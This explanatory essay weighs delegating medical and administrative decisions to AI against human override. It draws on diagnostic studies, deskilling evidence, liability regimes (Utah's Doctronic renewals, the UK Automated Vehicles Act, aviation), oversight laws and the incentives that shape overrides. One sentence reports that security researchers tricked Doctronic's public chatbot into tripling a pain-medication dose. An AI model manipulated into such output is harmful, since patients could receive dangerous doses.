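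In a study in *Science*, Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-preview model the triage notes for 76 real patients at a Boston emergency department. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* reports that the model reached the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases, while two experienced doctors did so in 55% and 50%. The model did not have to examine or question any of the patients.

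Even a better diagnosis may not make patients healthier. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where AI support improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The clinicians kept the final say, so the trial provides little evidence about how AI would do alone. Still, its results are a reason for any trial of delegation to measure patient outcomes.

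The AI models in most of these studies are now out of date, which strengthens the essay's argument, since current models would probably do better on the same cases. But testing current models on written cases would not show whether they can get the right facts from a frightened or confused patient. Emanuel accepts that AI needs more testing in real clinics and blames the shortage of such tests on unsettled rules about regulation, liability and payment.

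### When the doctor knows more, and when the patient wants someone to answer

An AI can be better than doctors on average and still be worse for some patients. Medical Economics notes that a few recent studies found doctors equal to AI or better, including at diagnosing atypical cases and an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, notes that when a prescription is due for renewal, whether the drug is still suitable can depend on new symptoms, laboratory results, missed doses or a change in what the patient wants from treatment. A doctor who knows the patient may have information the AI lacks.

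This objection works only if doctors can tell which cases are the exceptions. If they can't, they will override the AI in the wrong cases, as most of the bail judges did.

*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) summarises a commentary by two doctors, Parsons and Rodman, who offer a different reason to keep doctors in charge. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but argue that choosing a treatment means deciding which risks a particular patient should take, which often has no single correct answer. In their view, the doctor's lasting role is accountability, which means little unless the doctor still thinks the decision through and has something to lose if it turns out badly.

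Their condition is hard to meet. A doctor who signs whatever the AI recommends does not meet it, and neither does one who has 20 seconds per case. Their argument supports having a doctor discuss with a patient whether a stronger drug is worth the side effects, but it gives much less support to requiring a doctor to approve every diagnosis.

*The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), from the American Medical Association (AMA), accepts that doctors need not keep every task they perform today, but says patients will continue to rely on them for accountability that technology alone cannot provide. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, conceded that Emanuel may be right about the tasks but replied that medicine "is not a collection of tasks". The AMA has an interest in the outcome because its members' work is at stake.

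Wachter compares doctors to doormen. Doormen no longer need to open the door where it's automatic, but expensive buildings still employ them because they also do things like accept parcels and listen to complaints. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that, unlike keeping a doorman, keeping a less accurate doctor in charge might kill someone. The disagreement is partly about how much accuracy a patient would give up for a person who knows them and will answer for the decision. Surveys of doctors can't settle that, because patients might feel differently. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that 99% of doctors in a survey by the physician network Sermo wanted to keep final authority.

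An emergency doctor who has joined an AI company argues in *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) that cost and shortages leave many Americans choosing between AI and no care at all. For someone who has run out of blood pressure tablets and can't get an appointment, an AI slightly worse than a good doctor could still be a great improvement.

### Does using AI make doctors worse?

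Both sides cite deskilling, the loss of skill that can follow when people stop practising a task. Emanuel and colleagues expect it to widen AI's lead over doctors, which strengthens the case for delegation. The AMA concludes instead that the profession must preserve its independent expertise to supervise AI. An August 2026 ethics paper from the American College of Physicians also treats deskilling as a harm to prevent, according to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026).

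The most prominent evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The study covered four Polish centres that introduced an AI for spotting adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. It compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

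| Colonoscopies | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth. Loss of skill is one explanation, but the study was observational, so other things may have changed at the same time. Critics pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, which could have left doctors more tired or hurried. Loss of skill at working without AI also can't easily explain the last row of the table, where detection was lower after the introduction of AI even when doctors were using it. The patients may have differed, or the doctors may have been overworked.

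Medical Economics describes deskilling as "already documented" among endoscopists, which is too strong a claim to base on a single observational study. A more convincing test would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for several months, then compare their performance without it to that of doctors who hadn't used it.

If the effect is real, the right response depends on whether anyone will need the skill again. A hospital that delegated a task permanently to a reliable AI could accept some loss. But Emanuel himself says hospitals will need skilled doctors when a power cut or cyberattack takes their computers offline. Those doctors would have to take over suddenly after years of little practice, so the hospital would have to pay for regular practice without AI, even if patients in those sessions got slightly worse care.

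### Letting the AI take the cases it is sure about

Under partial delegation, the AI decides cases where its confidence is above a set level, and people decide the rest. The best policy in the 2026 fact-checking experiment worked this way. Some medical systems already have a similar design. UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2025, tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take, but only within limits that a clinician sets. It can also withhold its advice or direct the patient to seek help.

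Suppose an AI is highly confident about 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 98% of them right, but gets only 70% of the other 200 right. A doctor gets 92% of the first group right and 80% of the second (all figures are invented). The AI is better overall, with 924 right answers to the doctor's 896. But if the AI decides the first group and the doctor decides the second, they get 944 right, because the doctor takes over only the cases where the doctor is more accurate and doesn't overrule the AI on the rest.

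Now suppose the company improves the AI so that it can also decide the easier half of the remaining 200 cases, and it gets 95 of those 100 right. The doctor would have got 90 of them right, and gets 70 of the hardest 100 right.

| Cases the AI settles | AI right | Cases left to the doctor | Doctor right | Doctor's accuracy | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,000 | 896 | 90% | 896 |
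| 800 | 784 | 200 | 160 | 80% | 944 |
| 900, after the improvement | 879 | 100 | 70 | 70% | 949 |

The doctor's accuracy falls from 90% to 70% although her skill has not changed. A manager who looked only at that figure might conclude that she was getting worse, or that the AI should take her remaining cases too. The manager should instead compare her accuracy with the AI's on the same cases.

The hard cases also take longer. If an easy case takes the doctor two minutes and a hard one ten, the original 1,000 cases take her 60 hours. When the AI settles 800 of them, her caseload falls by 80%, but she still has more than 33 hours of work. A hospital that cut her hours by 80% would leave her less than four minutes for each hard case. If lack of practice on ordinary cases reduced her accuracy on the hard ones from 80% to 70%, the total number of correct decisions would fall from 944 to 924, no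 better than the AI alone.

Partial delegation depends on the AI being less confident when it is likely to be wrong. In the example, nobody looks at the 16 cases it gets wrong with high confidence. If the hospital bought a new scanner and the AI became less accurate without becoming less confident, that number could rise unnoticed. To detect such a change, the hospital could have doctors decide a random sample of the confident cases without seeing the AI's answers. This would also give the doctors some practice on ordinary cases.

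A doctor who never saw those 16 cases had no control over them, so it would make little sense for her to answer for them. The company controls how well the AI's confidence matches its accuracy, and whoever sets the confidence level decides how many cases go through without a person seeing them. Emanuel told Southwick that someone has to settle who is responsible for such mistakes before AI is widely used.

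### When authority and responsibility change hands

Four arrangements show how responsibility can move with a decision, or fail to: an eye test that runs without a doctor, Britain's law on self-driving vehicles, an aviation rule that predates modern AI, and Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals.

| Arrangement | When authority passes | When responsibility passes | What happens at handover |
|---|---|---|---|
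| LumineticsCore eye screening | When a clinic submits the patient's images | At the same time, for the accuracy of the result, by the maker's own undertaking | The clinic refers patients with a positive result to an eye specialist |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | When the person switches on an authorised self-driving feature | At the same time, for how the vehicle drives | The vehicle demands that the person take over, and her immunity ends when the time allowed runs out |
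| Aircraft collision avoidance | When the system tells the pilot to climb or descend | When the aircraft leaves its cleared path or the pilot reports the instruction | The controller resumes responsibility after an exchange of messages with the crew |
| Utah prescription renewals | In stages, as doctors stop approving each renewal | Not clearly settled | The AI refers some requests to a doctor |

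LumineticsCore, originally called IDx-DR, is software that checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The FDA authorised it in 2018 for adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with the condition. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and no doctor has to interpret the images. The software gives no result if the images are too poor. If it reports more than mild disease, the patient should see a specialist; otherwise, it recommends another test in 12 months.

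Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, says it accepts liability for the system's diagnostic performance and carries malpractice insurance. This fits what each party controls. The clinic can take good photographs and test the right patients, but it can't check the diagnosis. In the trial behind the FDA's decision, the system detected about 87% of patients with more than mild disease, so the company knows it will miss some and can build the cost into its price.

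The promise comes from a company, not a law, so a patient could still sue the clinic. It also doesn't cover a clinic that uses the system on the wrong patients. Care can also fail at the handover, when people take over the decision again. A correct positive result doesn't help a patient if nobody arranges the specialist's appointment.

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person in the driving seat who switches on a feature that the government has authorised as self-driving becomes the "user-in-charge". She then can't be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives, including for offences like speeding, but she still has duties unrelated to driving, such as having insurance. The company behind the vehicle, the "authorised self-driving entity", answers to the regulator for the driving instead. A separate 2018 law makes the insurer compensate the victim first and lets it recover the money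 from whoever was at fault.

If the vehicle reaches a situation it can't handle, it issues a "transition demand". The person keeps her immunity while she prepares to take over, but loses it when the allotted time runs out, even if she has not touched the wheel. A fixed deadline makes it clear to courts who was responsible, but a driver's understanding of the road returns gradually. If the time is too short, she becomes legally responsible before she has real control. The Act therefore relies on regulators to make sure that she gets enough warning and that the vehicle can deal safely with a driver who fails to respond. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so no court cases yet show how well this works.

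Aviation has the clearest case of professionals handing a decision to a machine. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that detects nearby aircraft and, if a collision looks imminent, issues an instruction to climb or descend. The system follows fixed rules and does not learn. Under International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) procedures, pilots must follow its instruction even if an air traffic controller tells them to do the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

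The 2002 collision over Überlingen in southern Germany shows why pilots need a clear rule about which instruction to follow. A controller told the crew of a Russian airliner to descend, while the instruction from their collision-avoidance system was to climb. They followed the controller. The pilots of a cargo aircraft also descended, following their own system's instruction, and the two aircraft collided, killing 71 people. Each system's instruction relied on the other crew obeying theirs, so neither worked once the airliner's crew overrode their system.

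Once an aircraft departs from its clearance to follow the system, or the pilot reports the system's instruction, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. The controller becomes responsible again when he acknowledges the crew's report that they are back on their cleared path, or when they are returning to it and acknowledge a new clearance from him. "Responsible" here means having the task of separating the aircraft. The rule does not decide who pays for a crash, and the controller could still be to blame for letting the aircraft get so close.

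A hospital could copy the spoken exchange at the end. An AI handing a patient back to a doctor could remain in charge until she confirmed that she had taken over, so that neither could assume the other was dealing with the patient. But an aircraft manoeuvre is usually over within a minute or so, and the crew soon know whether it worked, while a wrong prescription may harm a patient over months.

In December 2025, Utah began a trial in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The state made a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with the company (Open Minds, *Doctronic AI Begins Renewing Prescriptions For Those With Chronic Disease In Utah*) and waived certain rules for a year (Fortune, 2026). The trial covers 192 drugs, and the AI cannot issue new prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), by the Stanford law professor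 Michelle Mello, describes two safeguards. Doctors review the AI's output for the first 250 patients, and the system automatically escalates some requests.

In June 2026, the American College of Physicians wrote to Utah's medical licensing board about the state's use of AI to renew prescriptions. The letter said the state had described the current phase as including physician review, with the aim of eventually letting renewals go ahead without a doctor's approval. Early coverage had given the impression that the AI already had this authority. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described renewals "without physician involvement". The College argued that even if the AI and the reviewing doctors often agreed, this would not be enough to show that the AI is safe alone.

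A small review can reveal an AI that is often wrong, but it can't rule out rare errors, which matter more once the AI handles many patients. Suppose doctors reviewed 250 renewals and found no harmful ones. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate of harmful renewals could still be as high as about 1.2%, or 1,200 in 100,000 renewals.

In a letter of 20 April, the licensing board had asked the state to suspend the trial. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that the letter warned that patients could stay on outdated or inadequate treatment "for months or years" if they had no contact with a doctor. Security researchers had also tricked Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a dose of pain medication, although Utah's version has some separate safeguards. The state's AI office was still going ahead with the trial in late July,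 according to a letter that Public Citizen (2026) and other groups sent to the Federation of State Medical Boards.

Responsibility is less settled than the timetable for reducing review. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, as saying that Doctronic has malpractice insurance and that Utah is considering shared liability. Insurance improves a patient's chance of collecting damages from the company, but it does not establish when the company is liable. If an AI renews a drug that a doctor first prescribed two years ago, and the patient's kidneys have since begun to fail, the patient could blame the company for renewing it or the doctor for not arranging a blood test. Utah could settle this before it ends the review phase by making Doctronic responsible for every renewal that no doctor approves, and a doctor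 responsible for an escalated request only once she has accepted it.

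## Rules that make a human override usable

Utah is testing whether an AI can renew prescriptions without a doctor, but other lawmakers have required a person to make certain decisions. Some of their laws require little more than a person's involvement. Others also specify what that person must know, consider or be able to do.

### Laws that require a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the European Union a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly, as a loan refusal can. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

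Because of the word "solely", a bank could seemingly avoid the rule by having an employee confirm every automated refusal with a click. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited this option in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. The lender that receives a score formally makes the decision, but the court held that calculating the score already counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judgment therefore depends on who has real authority, not just formal authority.

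Britain wrote a similar idea into its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person. Ministers can specify what does or doesn't count as meaningful. The Act is otherwise more permissive than the GDPR, because it allows most solely automated decisions as long as the people affected can learn about them, comment on them, contest them and ask for a human to intervene.

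California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is more specific about what the human must do. A health insurer's software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issue may do so, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The ban does not cover approvals. That makes sense, because a wrong denial can harm the patient's health, whereas the insurer bears the cost of a wrong approval.

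Even a rule this detailed does not specify how long the doctor must spend. In 2023, ProPublica reported that over two months, doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims picked out by software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting misleading and said the process was a way to speed up payment for routine tests. Nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, but a regulator would need the insurer's time records to find out how long the doctors had spent. California's September 2026 law against firing workers on the basis of AI alone has the same problem, because a manager may sign a dismissal without examining the reasons for it.

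The EU's AI Act comes closest to describing a usable override. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the company that supplies such a system to design it so that people can effectively oversee it. *Article 26* sets out what the organisation using the system must do, including whom it may choose as overseers. The two articles cover three of the five conditions for a real override.

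| Condition | What the AI Act requires |
|---|---|
| Causal power | Overseers can disregard, override or reverse the output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely |
| Access to the facts | Overseers can understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output |
| Competence | The organisation assigns people with the necessary competence and training |
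| Time | No explicit requirement, though overseers must have "the necessary support" |
| No punishment | No explicit requirement, though overseers must have the necessary "authority" |

A court could interpret "support" to include time and "authority" to include protection from punishment. Until one does, an employer could give its staff an override button, a training course and 20 seconds per case, and claim to have complied. Article 14 also calls for awareness of over-reliance but does not mention under-reliance. This omission is strange in a law meant to reduce risks, because a needless override can harm a patient as much as a missed error.

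The Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a list of suspects. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities. Separate confirmation matters because a second checker adds almost nothing if both people simply trust the system. If their errors are unrelated and each accepts one false match in ten, both will accept only one in 100.

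It is also unclear how to test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough to meet Article 26. Such a chart shows only who has formal authority, which was already clear.

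Organisations have longer to improve than they expected. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

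### Green's objection

All these laws assume that a person in a position to catch an AI's mistakes will catch them. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that this assumption is mostly false. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents about two controversial risk-assessment tools. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some required that a person be free to override the algorithm, and some required "meaningful" human input. Washington State, for instance, lets public agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only if people meaningfully review those decisions.

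Green identifies two flaws in these policies. The first is that, on the evidence, people can't reliably do any of the things the policies ask of them. The second, which follows from the first, is that policies meant to protect the public end up protecting the agency and its supplier. An agency that wants to adopt an error-prone tool can answer its critics by promising that a person will check the results. That promise makes the tool easier to adopt without making it any better, and when something goes wrong, the person who checked can be blamed.

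Later evidence mostly supports the first claim. Nine in ten of the bail judges studied after Green's article did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, also warns against assuming that clinicians will review AI output effectively and consistently, partly because they may be less likely to consider other diagnoses once an AI has suggested a plausible one. Green has since added that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule (Financial Times, quoted in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

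Human oversight doesn't always fail. Child-welfare hotline workers noticed when a fault had corrupted their risk scores, and one judge in ten improved on the algorithm. The evidence shows that oversight often fails as organisations have set it up, but other ways of setting it up may work better.

The second claim is harder to test. To confirm it, someone would have to find systems that an agency would have rejected if it couldn't promise human oversight. Green's survey shows that many policies allow the use of an algorithm only if a human is involved, so the incentive exists, but the survey does not show how often agencies have acted on that incentive.

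### Proof before adoption

Green would still allow algorithms and human oversight, but he would require agencies to justify their use in advance, in two stages. First, an agency must explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency may not use it, however many people check its output. Second, the agency must publish this justification and obtain public review and approval before using the algorithm.

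A hospital could adapt the first stage for its bleed detector. It might take 1,000 old head scans whose correct diagnoses are now known, have its own radiologists read them with the AI at their normal speed, and compare the results with those of the radiologists alone and the AI alone. This would show whether the radiologists' overrides help, which an organisational chart can't show. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, by Gaube and colleagues, supports this kind of test because it defines oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

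The proposal also has drawbacks. Radiologists who know they are taking part in a test may pay more attention than usual. Preparing the evidence and waiting for approval also take time, and meanwhile the old way of deciding continues without anyone having to prove that it works. If human decisions are bad enough, a demanding test for algorithms could leave people worse off. A fair version of the proposal would compare the new arrangement with the existing one instead of with an ideal.

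An approval also goes out of date. A review before adoption can't catch a fault like the one that corrupted the hotline's scores. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish several layers of oversight. A radiologist corrects the report on one patient as she reads the scan, but she couldn't tell from a single scan if the AI's error rate had doubled. A system designer looks at many cases together, notices that the AI is getting worse and retrains it. A compliance officer can order changes if patient reports suggest that the hospital is breaking its obligations.

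### Why keep individual review?

Defenders of individual review can reply that it does more than catch errors. Green himself cites an argument by Binns (2020) that justice to an individual requires human judgement when a decision involves ethical questions or unusual circumstances. An algorithm treats an applicant as one of many people with similar data. Suppose a woman has missed only six loan payments, all because she was in hospital. If the data contain only the missed payments, even a very accurate algorithm will treat her like someone who chose not to pay. The institution's approval of the algorithm months earlier doesn't correct this.

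This is a good argument for letting someone hear her case, but a weaker one for having an employee look at every application, because an employee who sees only the algorithm's data won't learn about the hospital stay. If the applicant requests a review, she can supply that fact herself. The GDPR offers roughly this through its right to contest certain automated decisions.

Review on request can also miss people who are ill, busy or unaware that an algorithm was involved, because they may never ask for it. When a decision is urgent or irreversible, a person may have to review it before it causes harm. The two positions can therefore be combined. Green's test can show whether routine checking by employees is worthwhile, and a right to a hearing lets people raise facts that nobody could have tested for in advance.

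### Making disagreement cost no more than agreement

Even with a well-designed law, the consequences at work of an override that turns out badly depend largely on the employer's own rules. The simplest such rule is a promise not to discipline anyone for an override made in good faith. US aviation regulations have long had a comparable rule. In an emergency that requires immediate action, a pilot may deviate from the flight rules as far as the emergency demands, and must send a written report only if the aviation authority requests one.

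Such protection would remove the employer's part of the deviation penalty, but there is little evidence that this would change real decisions. In the chest X-ray experiment, most of the AI's bad influence remained even when radiologists expected no record of its advice. Protection may therefore reduce expert conformity, but it will not eliminate automation bias.

An employer's promise to protect professionals who override an AI in good faith doesn't bind a court. The promise can also fail within the organization, because after a patient has died, a manager may decide that the override was never reasonable. The employer can reduce this risk by defining good faith in advance. For example, the policy might protect a radiologist who opened the full scan and recorded what she saw before dismissing the AI's flag.

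Requiring written reasons for an override can unintentionally penalize it. Under New Jersey's bail law, a judge who departs from a risk assessment's recommendation on how to release a defendant has to explain why. The rule makes judges think about departures, but it also means less paperwork if they agree. The obvious correction is to require reasons for following the AI as well.

Requiring a written explanation for every decision could take a lot of time. Suppose a radiologist receives 100 flags a week from the software, accepts 80 and rejects 20, and needs three minutes to write down her reasons for each decision (the figures are invented). Explaining only the rejections takes an hour, while explaining everything takes five. If the software instead waits until she has made each decision and then selects one in five at random for her to explain, she again spends about an hour, and disagreeing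 no longer takes more time on average than agreeing.

None of the studies discussed so far tested symmetric reasons, so the case for them is only an argument. They could easily become a ritual, with a radiologist writing "agree with AI" 16 times a week or having another AI write her reasons. The requirement is more useful if she has to name something she saw on the scan, since she can't do that without looking.

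Audits have the same asymmetry. An employer that investigates only overrides gives its staff a reason not to override, and McLaughlin and Spiess mention the wish to avoid audits as one source of the deviation penalty. The employer also misses the wrong recommendations that staff accept. In the 1,000-case example, an audit of all 120 overrides would find the expert's 90 harmful ones but none of the 70 wrong recommendations she accepted.

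To find both kinds of error, an employer could randomly sample 100 overrides and 100 acceptances. With that expert, it should expect about 75 mistakes among the overrides and eight among the acceptances. It then has to scale these figures up to the full 120 overrides and 880 acceptances. A manager who compared 75 with eight directly would wrongly conclude that accepting advice was almost harmless.

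Gaube and colleagues give the example of a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses of bleeding. She should judge a sample of scans without seeing what the AI or her colleague concluded, or she may go along with the AI too. A small sample can also miss rare errors. If one accepted recommendation in 100 is wrong, a sample of 50 will contain no errors about 60% of the time. The employer would need larger samples, planted errors or several months of results to draw any conclusion.

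### Learning whose overrides help

An audit helps the employer, but the expert improves only if she hears the results. Feedback seemed to help in earlier experiments, but in many jobs nobody knows the right answer until much later, if ever. Britain's breast-screening programme partly solves this with a scheme called PERFORMS, in which readers examine sets of mammograms with known diagnoses and find out how they did. A hospital could give readers similar sets with the AI switched on and tell each reader which of her overrides helped.

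Feedback based on a small number of cases can mislead. Suppose exactly half of a radiologist's overrides are right in the long run and she makes 12 a month. In about one month in five, bad luck alone will leave her with four or fewer correct overrides. If she responds by deferring to the AI until a good month restores her confidence, the feedback has made her less consistent without improving her judgment. She could act on quarterly or yearly figures broken down by type of case.

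Managers may prefer a single number, such as a target for how often staff override the AI. The hiring managers who made frequent exceptions had worse results, which gives some support for a limit, but nobody tested one on them. naviHealth reportedly set a 1% target for its care managers, which shows how a limit can leave experts with no real authority.

A target for the number of overrides also doesn't measure whether they are correct. Suppose an AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, so the employer asks for about 100 overrides. An expert who overrides exactly the 100 wrong answers meets the target and is right in all 1,000 cases. Another expert could meet it by overriding 100 right answers and accepting all the wrong ones, and would be right in only 800. The number of overrides is more useful as a reason to check how someone is working. If a radiologist hasn't overridden the AI once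 in six months, someone should check whether she is still reading the scans, but the count alone doesn't show that she has done anything wrong.

### Judging how the expert decided

An employer can also hold experts accountable for how they reached a decision, regardless of how it turned out. In a 1999 review of research on accountability, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think most carefully and self-critically when they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. If they knew what the audience wanted to hear, they could simply say that. The audience must also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, be interested in accuracy, and be more interested in the process than in a specific outcome.

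The last condition is hard to meet with AI, because if a hospital has just spent a large sum on a bleed detector, its radiologists can guess which answer management would like. The review covers psychological experiments from before modern AI, so applying it to AI advice is an inference. That inference is consistent with the two-reading result, in which mock jurors were more lenient when a more careful process led to the same mistake.

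McLaughlin and Spiess describe a form of process accountability that already exists in the United States, where evaluators assess judges on the reasoning in their written opinions, not on how individual trials turned out. They also point out a weakness: the evaluators often know what happened next, which the judge did not, and this can affect their view of the reasoning even if they try to ignore it. A hospital could hide the outcome from whoever reviews a radiologist's work. It could also include some cases that ended well, so that being under review doesn't reveal that something went wrong.

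Process rules can also go wrong if a manager defines good process with a checklist that includes "followed the AI's recommendation" because it is easy to check. The radiologist would then face a deviation penalty for every override, including the correct ones. A better checklist would cover whether she looked at the scan before seeing the AI's flag, used what she knew about the patient, and asked for help when she was unsure.

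### Withholding advice when the AI is unsure

The rules so far change how other people react to an expert's decision. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest changing the advice instead. If an expert faces a penalty for going against a recommendation, the AI can remove the penalty by making no recommendation. Little is lost when the recommendation would have added little, as in borderline cases. They cite a sepsis-prediction system by Shashikumar and others (2021) that can answer "I don't know".

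In the earlier example of a doctor deciding whether to test patients, she should test those whose risk is above 10%, but because of the deviation penalty she tests flagged patients above 5% and cleared patients only above about 18%. Suppose the AI estimates a risk of 11% for 1,000 patients and flags them, and estimates 9% for another 1,000 and clears them. After examining the patients herself, the doctor raises her risk estimate by four percentage points for half of them and lowers it by four for the other half.

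| Patients | What the doctor does with the AI's advice | Cost | What she does without it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at 11% | Tests everyone | 890 | Tests only those whose examination was worrying | 740 |
| 1,000 at 9% | Sends everyone home | 810 | Tests only those whose examination was worrying | 660 |

With the advice, the doctor's examination doesn't change anyone's treatment. Without it, she uses what she found, and the total cost falls from 1,700 to 1,400. She doesn't need to know whether the AI estimated 9% or 11%, because she would make the same decisions either way.

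The AI must not withhold advice in too many cases. Suppose it also gave no advice on 1,000 patients whom it put at a 19% risk. The doctor could no longer tell them apart from the other patients without advice. A patient with a reassuring examination could have a risk of 5%, 7% or 15%, which averages 9%, so she would send all such patients home, including those at 15% whom she ought to test. That mistake would add 250 to the total cost and cancel most of the gain of 300.

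A simpler remedy is to change only the alert threshold. Suppose doctors fear a penalty for overruling a flag but not for overruling a clearance. McLaughlin and Spiess show that, under certain assumptions and at least for small penalties, the AI should then flag fewer patients than it would if there were no penalty. Fewer doctors would face a flag they were afraid to dismiss. So the threshold that makes an AI most accurate alone isn't necessarily the best one for an AI that gives advice.

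McLaughlin and Spiess later tested several kinds of advice in an experiment, reported in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (2024). In it, 1,083 people recruited online each made 25 hiring decisions about invented applicants. Participants could see which job an applicant wanted, while the algorithm had data only on the applicant's personality type. Every applicant for an engineering job was good, compared with 60% for sales and 40% for communications. A perfectly rational person who knew only the job, or only the personality type, would have been right 76% of the time.

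| Advice | Correct decisions | Departures from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Standard: the likeliest answer for each personality type | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Standard, but withheld for types where the job mattered more | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Focused: the likeliest answer for sales and communications applicants only | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Focused, and withheld for some types | 80.1% | 28.2% |

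Withholding some of the standard advice improved decisions by 2.6 percentage points. But the most successful design withheld nothing and gave the advice that was best for everyone except the engineers, whom participants could judge perfectly well without help. Withholding some recommendations in this design as well brought no further gain, and the small difference between the two versions could be due to chance. A perfectly rational person would have done best with the combined version, so McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that it was too complicated. More than a third of the participants who received advice got at least one question about their own algorithm wrong.

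The focused algorithm sometimes recommended rejecting an engineer, who was certain to be good, and relied on the participant to overrule it, which participants mostly did. They departed from its advice more often than from the standard advice and made better decisions, which is another reason to be wary of a target for override rates. But nobody in the experiment risked punishment for disagreeing. An employer that adopted focused advice while disciplining people for overrides could turn away its best applicants.

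For the same reason, the experiment supports withholding as a way to combine two people's worth of knowledge, but it provides no direct evidence that withholding relieves fear of blame. Participants were also told exactly how jobs and personality types related to quality, which no real manager knows.

In a hospital, much would depend on how the AI decides that it is unsure. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, argues that organisations should base their trust mainly on outside validation rather than the confidence an AI reports. An AI that is wrong but confident will still give its bad advice. If a bleed detector displays nothing both when it finds no bleed and when it can't tell, a radiologist may take the blank display to mean there is no bleed. When the detector can't tell, it should state that it has made no assessment.

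### How the rules compare

The last column of the table describes the evidence on whether each rule works. Several rules address well-documented problems, but nobody has tested those rules yet.

| Rule | Power or penalty it changes | Failure it addresses | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement for a human decision | Gives a person formal authority | Decisions that no person considers | Argument; field studies of overrides are mostly discouraging |
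| Proof before adoption that oversight works | Limits the institution's power to adopt a system | Oversight in name only | Argument, drawing on field studies and experiments |
| Protection for good-faith overrides | Removes the employer's part of the deviation penalty | Expert conformity | Model, and one small experiment on a related question |
| Reasons for following as well as departing | Makes the effort of agreeing and disagreeing equal | Expert conformity and careless acceptance | Argument |
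| Audits of accepted and rejected advice | Makes scrutiny equal | Over-reliance and under-reliance | Argument |
| Feedback to each expert | Adds information | Overriding in the wrong cases | Tentative comparison across experiments |
| Target for override rates | Adds a penalty for unusual rates | Too many harmful overrides | Indirect field evidence; can cause conformity |
| Judging the process | Reduces the penalty for bad luck | Fear of blame and careless decisions | Experiments, mostly without AI |
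| Withholding advice when the AI is unsure | Removes the recommendation that creates the penalty | Expert conformity in borderline cases | Model, and an experiment without any penalty |
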